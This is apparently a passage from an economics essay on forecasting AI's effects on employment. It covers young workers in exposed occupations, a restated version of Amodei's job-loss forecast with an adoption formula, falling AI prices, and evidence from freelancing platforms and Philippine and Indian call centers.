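Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", reasoning that almost everyone who wanted a job had one. But if AI were pushing people out of the labor force instead of into unemployment, the unemployment rate would not show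 it. Labor force participation is a better measure of that, although aging and lower immigration also affect the size of the labor force.

Some companies attribute layoffs to AI. Axios reported that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike did so when it cut 500 jobs. If a count of such layoffs came to 5,000 a month, that would be about 0.3 percent of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or fire each month at the 2015 rate. Any such count depends on the reasons companies choose to give, as the old survey of mass layoffs did for offshoring. A company may blame AI instead of weak sales, or avoid mentioning AI. The count would also leave out jobs that companies never fill.

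The clearest sign of an effect is among young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation. They found that employment fell among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, by 6 to 16 percent according to Massenkoff and McCrory's summary. Karger and colleagues cite a relative decline of 13 percent in the most exposed occupations, with little change for older workers. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than laying more off.

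Massenkoff and McCrory looked for the same pattern in the government's household survey, which follows people from month to month. Since late 2022 the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter of workers had moved much like that of workers with no exposure. They could have detected a gap of about one percentage point. But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations averaged 14 percent lower than in 2022, a drop that is only just statistically significant. Older workers showed no such drop. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in an old job, taken a different one or gone back to school. Those who were unemployed might not be counted under an exposed occupation, because someone looking for a first job has no previous occupation to report.

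In July 2026 McCrory repeated the comparison with newer data and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but hiring of young people into exposed jobs had weakened further over the past year.

Researchers still disagree about whether AI caused the drop in hiring. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found similar declines among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were the cause, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. Researchers at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed little. This is evidence against a large shift so far, but the national mix can stay steady while beginners in a few occupations find it harder to get hired.

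## Correcting AI forecasts for the old errors, and where the old record misleads

Each of the old errors suggests a rule for forecasting AI's effect on jobs. A forecaster who follows these rules still has to guess how fast employers will act, but must state the guess, and other people can check the result.

### What a forecast should contain

A forecast needs a date and a clear measure to be checked. In 2016 Ethan Mollick, now a well-known writer on AI at the Wharton business school, bet the economist Robert Seamans that robots would take half the jobs in warehousing within ten years, leaving about 450,000. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the industry now employs about 1.8 million people. Mollick was badly wrong, which is easy to see because his bet named an industry, a number and a year. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted in 2025 that AI would replace 80 percent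 of jobs by 2030, according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. His forecast has a number and a year, but "replace" could mean a layoff or just a change in someone's daily work.

The warehouse bet also shows why forecasters should give gross and net figures separately. Employment in the industry doubled over the ten years. If robots were doing a third of the work by the end, demand for that work must have tripled, because the two-thirds left to people was twice the original amount. A forecaster who counted only the work taken over by robots would have missed the larger growth in demand.

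Some gross losses involve no layoff. Molly Kinder, who studies AI at Brookings, told the Times that she no longer needed anyone for the basic research she used to give to students and recent graduates. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, the economist Jason Furman asked Anthropic's Peter McCrory whether a model that replaced his research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory said it was both, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). In the formula for net employment change, the assistant's job counts as a loss, and any hiring that follows from Furman's extra output counts as growth.

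The adoption rate, A, needs its own evidence. By spring 2026 nearly one American company in five told the Census Bureau that it had used AI in the previous two weeks, and in some industries the rate was twice as high. That figure is not a good estimate of A, because a company that drafts emails with AI counts as a user but may eliminate no jobs. Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on AI, expected AI to "reshape" more than half of American jobs within two or three years but to replace far fewer.

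A forecast should also name the ways employers can respond other than cutting staff. They can produce more, leave vacancies open, send the work to a cheaper country where someone does it with AI, or hold down pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimate a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people use Claude most, and no detectable change in employment. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

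That result may depend on a few occupations, because the decline was steepest among service workers, most of whom have little exposure to AI. R Street cites a Vanguard study that found the opposite, with the hundred or so most exposed occupations doing better than the rest on both jobs and real pay. Forecasters should therefore check several statistics and more than one measure of exposure.

The business cycle can also look like an effect of AI. McCrory pointed out in a July 2026 essay, summarized in Chinese in 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), that since 2022 the United States has had its largest labor market cooling on record outside a recession, and that young people suffer first when companies neither hire nor fire much. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* that hiring was stuck near 50,000 jobs a month by mid-November 2026.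 Anyone who measures AI's effect from 2022 is measuring from a peak, as BLS did when it started its projections from 2000.

The remaining rules are to compare the forecast with a naive benchmark and publish the score afterward. Furman closed the Harvard forum by asking McCrory to come back and report which of his forecasts had been wrong and why.

### Amodei's forecast, rewritten

No official data series can be used to check Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by May 2030. A workable substitute is the number of people aged 22 to 25 employed in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, with the list of occupations fixed in advance. Testing the forecast then means comparing the average for the year ending May 2030 with the average for the year ending May 2025.

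The change is N[(1 + G)(1 − EA) − 1]. For E, the exposed share, 0.9 is reasonable, because Anthropic's March report estimates that a language model could speed up 90 percent of office and administrative work. This is generous, since speeding up a task is easier for a model than doing it alone. For G, growth without AI, a forecaster might assume 2 percent over five years, a little more than BLS projects for all jobs.

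Two values of A cover the range of plausible adoption. The low value starts from the Stanford estimate that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percent relative to other jobs in about three years. At that pace, it would fall about 22 percent in five years. If AI caused half of that fall and the weak labor market caused the rest, EA is about 0.11 and A is 0.12. The high value comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's economists. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which makes A about 0.53.

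The table shows the change in employment for each value of A, in a recession, in normal times, and if cheaper office work leads customers to buy much more of it.

| | Recession (G = −5%) | Normal growth (G = 2%) | Strong demand (G = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low adoption (A = 0.12) | −15% | −9% | +7% |
| High adoption (A = 0.53) | −50% | −47% | −37% |

The rewritten forecast is that, without a recession or a surge in demand, the number of young people in these jobs will fall by 9 to 47 percent by May 2030. For every 100 initial jobs, AI would eliminate 11 to 49, and growth would add back 2. The naive benchmark, which assumes the whole recent decline continues, gives a fall of about 20 percent. Amodei's figure of one half requires A to reach 0.57, more than twice the recent pace even if AI caused all of that decline. Because the benchmark lies inside the forecast range, a forecaster who wants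 to beat it has to say how likely the high value is.

Writing the forecast this way also separates it from Amodei's other figure, unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. If about 3 million young people hold these jobs and half of them become unemployed, the national unemployment rate rises by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 4 percent to 10 percent would take about 10 million more unemployed people, so many older and more experienced workers would have to lose their jobs too.

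The model by Korinek and his colleagues already follows most of these rules. A scenario consists of five assumptions: how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity, how much of that use automates the work instead of assisting a worker, and how many new tasks appear for people. Roughly, the number of tasks affected corresponds to E, usage and the automated share to A, and productivity and new tasks to G. The model compares every result with an economy without AI.

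In the 2030 projections that Brown (2026) summarizes in *How AI might reshape the economy*, jobs hardly change if AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks. At 12 percent, white-collar employment falls about 4 percent and unemployment reaches 4.6 percent. At nearly a third, white-collar employment falls more than 20 percent and unemployment reaches almost 12 percent. Even then, employment falls much less than the share of work AI takes over, because demand for the work people still do rises as the economy grows richer.

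The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios and leave out recessions. Layoffs in the model cannot cause more layoffs by reducing spending. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from outside reviewers, some of whom doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, while others thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment.

### Why offshoring may be a poor guide

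The low adoption rate is extrapolated from the recent past, and AI might not keep to that pace. Offshoring could grow only as fast as foreign suppliers could hire. India's software and call-center industry added about 2.4 million people between 2005 and 2015. At that rate, India would have needed about 120 years to take on the 28.9 million jobs that Blinder scored 51 or higher, even if every new hire had replaced an American. Each recruit also needed training and a manager in a distant time zone.

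AI needs chips and electricity instead, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Supply growing this fast raises the upper limit on A and lets employers reach it sooner.

AI can also do some of the coordinating that made offshoring slow. An agent can write the brief, split up a project, and check the pieces overnight. At Harvard, McCrory suggested that AI agents could lower transaction costs enough to redraw the boundaries of firms, according to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese account of the forum. Malone made the same argument in the 1990s, when the technology was much weaker. This raises A again, although some of the work that leaves a company might go to freelancers rather than software.

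The exposed share, E, is also growing. Blinder assumed steady progress in communications without a breakthrough, so his E hardly moved. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. An E measured in 2023 is therefore too low for 2026, and certainly for 2030.

The wage gap that drove offshoring, $60 an hour against $6, offered a one-time tenfold saving, whereas the price of AI has kept falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later a newer model matched that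 score for 0.04 cents a question.

How fast prices fall depends on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, and Roodman and Bye find that it slows from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about 5-fold two years later. One reader objected that investors are subsidizing the prices. Even 5-fold a year is far faster than any price decline in offshoring.

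The analogy may fail most seriously for G. Americans who lost work to India could look for jobs that couldn't be done from India. The economist Anton Korinek said in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* that machines might learn newly invented jobs more efficiently than people, leaving displaced workers "nothing to switch to". Economic growth would then no longer bring job growth, and we couldn't rely on the reassuring record of past technologies.

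### What could still set the pace

None of these arguments shows that employers will act quickly. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale, told the Times that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitized them, and that companies ignored video calls until the pandemic. McCrory says a company has to reorganize its data and give the AI the right context before the company gains much, so it pays for years of experiments first.

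Liability and checking also limit how much cheap AI can save. Suppose a bank pays $4 for a person to handle a disputed charge. AI handles it for 40 cents, and an employee spends $1 worth of time checking the result. One case in fifty still goes wrong and costs the bank $50, an average of $1 per case, so the total is $2.40. If the price of the AI then falls 13-fold, to 3 cents, the total falls only 15 percent, to $2.03. Further savings have to come from fewer mistakes and less checking, which depend on how reliable the AI is.

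Reliability was still a limit in late 2026. In November, Epoch gave six models, including the top two on its capability index, tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for employees. Epoch is one small research organization, and models might meet its standard before long, but the result suggests that benchmark scores overstate how much of a job a company can hand over.

Demand for human work depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever gets cheaper. In Korinek's model, a task's share of spending is proportional to its relative cost raised to the power 1 − σ. For example, a service might spend half its budget on tasks AI does and half on tasks people do, and the AI tasks might then become 13 times cheaper.

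The model sets σ at 0.5, which reduces AI's share to 22 cents of each dollar and leaves 78 for people's tasks. If σ is 2, people's tasks get only 7 cents. Korinek and his colleagues note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Nobody yet knows, then, whether the same drop in price would leave human work with most of the service's value or very little of it.

### McCrory and Amodei

People at the same company have argued both sides. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI works as a "general labor substitute for humans". In a July essay, McCrory wrote that so far it makes skilled workers more productive. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory's evidence was that Claude does not do all the tasks of any occupation in the government's O*NET database, and that people with more expertise get better results from it. Job advertisements for software engineers had been rising since May 2025, faster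 than for other jobs.

Amodei had briefly moved toward McCrory's view in May, when he argued that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become ten times as productive. By the formula, employment then holds steady only if (1 + G)(1 − 0.9) = 1. G must therefore be 9, meaning customers want ten times as much as before. Demand for software could conceivably grow that much, but it is hard to imagine the same for mortgage paperwork.

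McCrory limited his forecast to twelve months and said it would be wrong if unemployment in exposed jobs diverged from unemployment in other jobs, or if human expertise came to matter less when people direct AI agents. This is good practice, but the deadline limits what the outcome can prove, because almost all the differences between the scenarios he helped write appear after 2027. A calm labor market in July 2027 would fit the extreme scenario nearly as well as the modest one. Anthropic also leaves the question open, writing in its economic policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor".

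### Economists change their minds

Many economists who had dismissed forecasts like Amodei's took them more seriously in 2026. The Times reported in April that most still saw little evidence of disruption in the data but had begun to expect it. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a problem step by step. Others changed their minds because of agents such as Claude Code, which writes software on its own. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania, who helped rate the tasks that language models can speed up, said that AI had not yet hit the labor market, "but I think it's coming".

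Others moved the opposite way. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose Stanford team had documented the fall in young workers' employment, said in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He still expected entry-level jobs to suffer. The two sides now agree somewhat more that few jobs have been lost nationally so far and that beginners face real trouble. Some of the new concern rests on economists' own use of the tools, which is good evidence about E but weak evidence about A.

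### Freelancers as an early test

AI's effects should appear in online freelancing before they appear in ordinary employment. A client who buys 500-word product descriptions can stop tomorrow without layoffs, severance or reorganization, so buyers can respond quickly once AI can do the work.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou tested this on Upwork in a 2024 *Organization Science* study. They compared freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected strongly, such as proofreading and copyediting, with freelancers in other occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Within months the exposed group was getting about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earning about 5 percent less. A strong record did not protect freelancers, and the best ones may have lost more than the rest.

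Later studies of job postings found larger effects. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu examined more than a million posts on a large platform. Eight months after ChatGPT appeared, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21 percent relative to posts for work AI could not easily do. After image generators arrived, posts for image work fell 17 percent. Ole Teutloff and colleagues sorted about 3 million posts by skill and found that demand for skills AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below its earlier trend. The drop was sharpest for jobs of one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

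The 2 percent and the 21 percent measure different things. Hui and his coauthors followed people who were already working on the platform, and an established freelancer can keep busy while the number of new posts falls. All three studies compare some kinds of work with others, so they cannot give the net effect. If displaced copywriters start bidding for other work, they lower earnings in the comparison group too, and the studies understate the damage. Upwork's clients spent about $4 billion in both 2022 and 2024, so total spending on the platform did not collapse.

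A relative drop of a fifth in eight months is still much faster than anything in the offshoring record. Forrester expected 6 percent of jobs in its occupations to move over more than a decade. But these tasks are the best case for AI because they are short, the buyer can judge the result at a glance, and the freelancer needs to know little about the client. The same traits made them suitable for freelancers. Strassmann objected to Malone that the valuable work depends on knowing how a company's parts fit together, and the need for that knowledge now gives employees some protection from software as well as from freelancers. The freelance results are therefore better treated as an upper limit on how fast the same change could reach employees.

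### Call centers in the Philippines and India

Offshored call centers come next, because companies buy their work by contract and measure every call. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Beginners gained around 30 percent, while the best agents gained almost nothing.

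If the number of calls stayed the same, 15 percent more output per agent would mean about 13 percent fewer agents. But employment in the Philippine industry kept rising, from about 1.8 million in 2024 to just under 2 million in 2025. Either G was large enough to cover the gain or few companies had put such tools to full use. Some of the growth may come from AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who has talked to people in the Philippines, told Transformer that AI had let firms there cut prices and put more pressure on American companies. An American call handler could then lose her job to someone in Manila who uses AI, and a forecaster who counted only automation would miss that loss.

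Some companies that went further later reversed course. In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, most of them at outside suppliers. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had hurt quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The same year the Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped a plan to replace 45 call-center workers with a voice bot after the union showed that calls were rising. A forecaster who used either company's first announcement to estimate A would have set it too high, at least for that year.

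India's technology industry slowed earlier, adding about 450,000 workers in the year to March 2022 but only 60,000 in the year to March 2024 and 126,000 in the year after that. Much of the slowdown began before companies used AI widely, when clients cut their budgets after the pandemic boom. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, the largest Indian supplier, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI's productivity gains were the cause. The study of companies that adopted GitHub Copilot was too imprecise to show whether AI has changed hiring in India.

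The Philippine industry's own plan offers a clearer test because it sets a target of 2.5 million workers by 2028. Reaching it would take roughly 200,000 more workers each year, but recent growth has been closer to 100,000.
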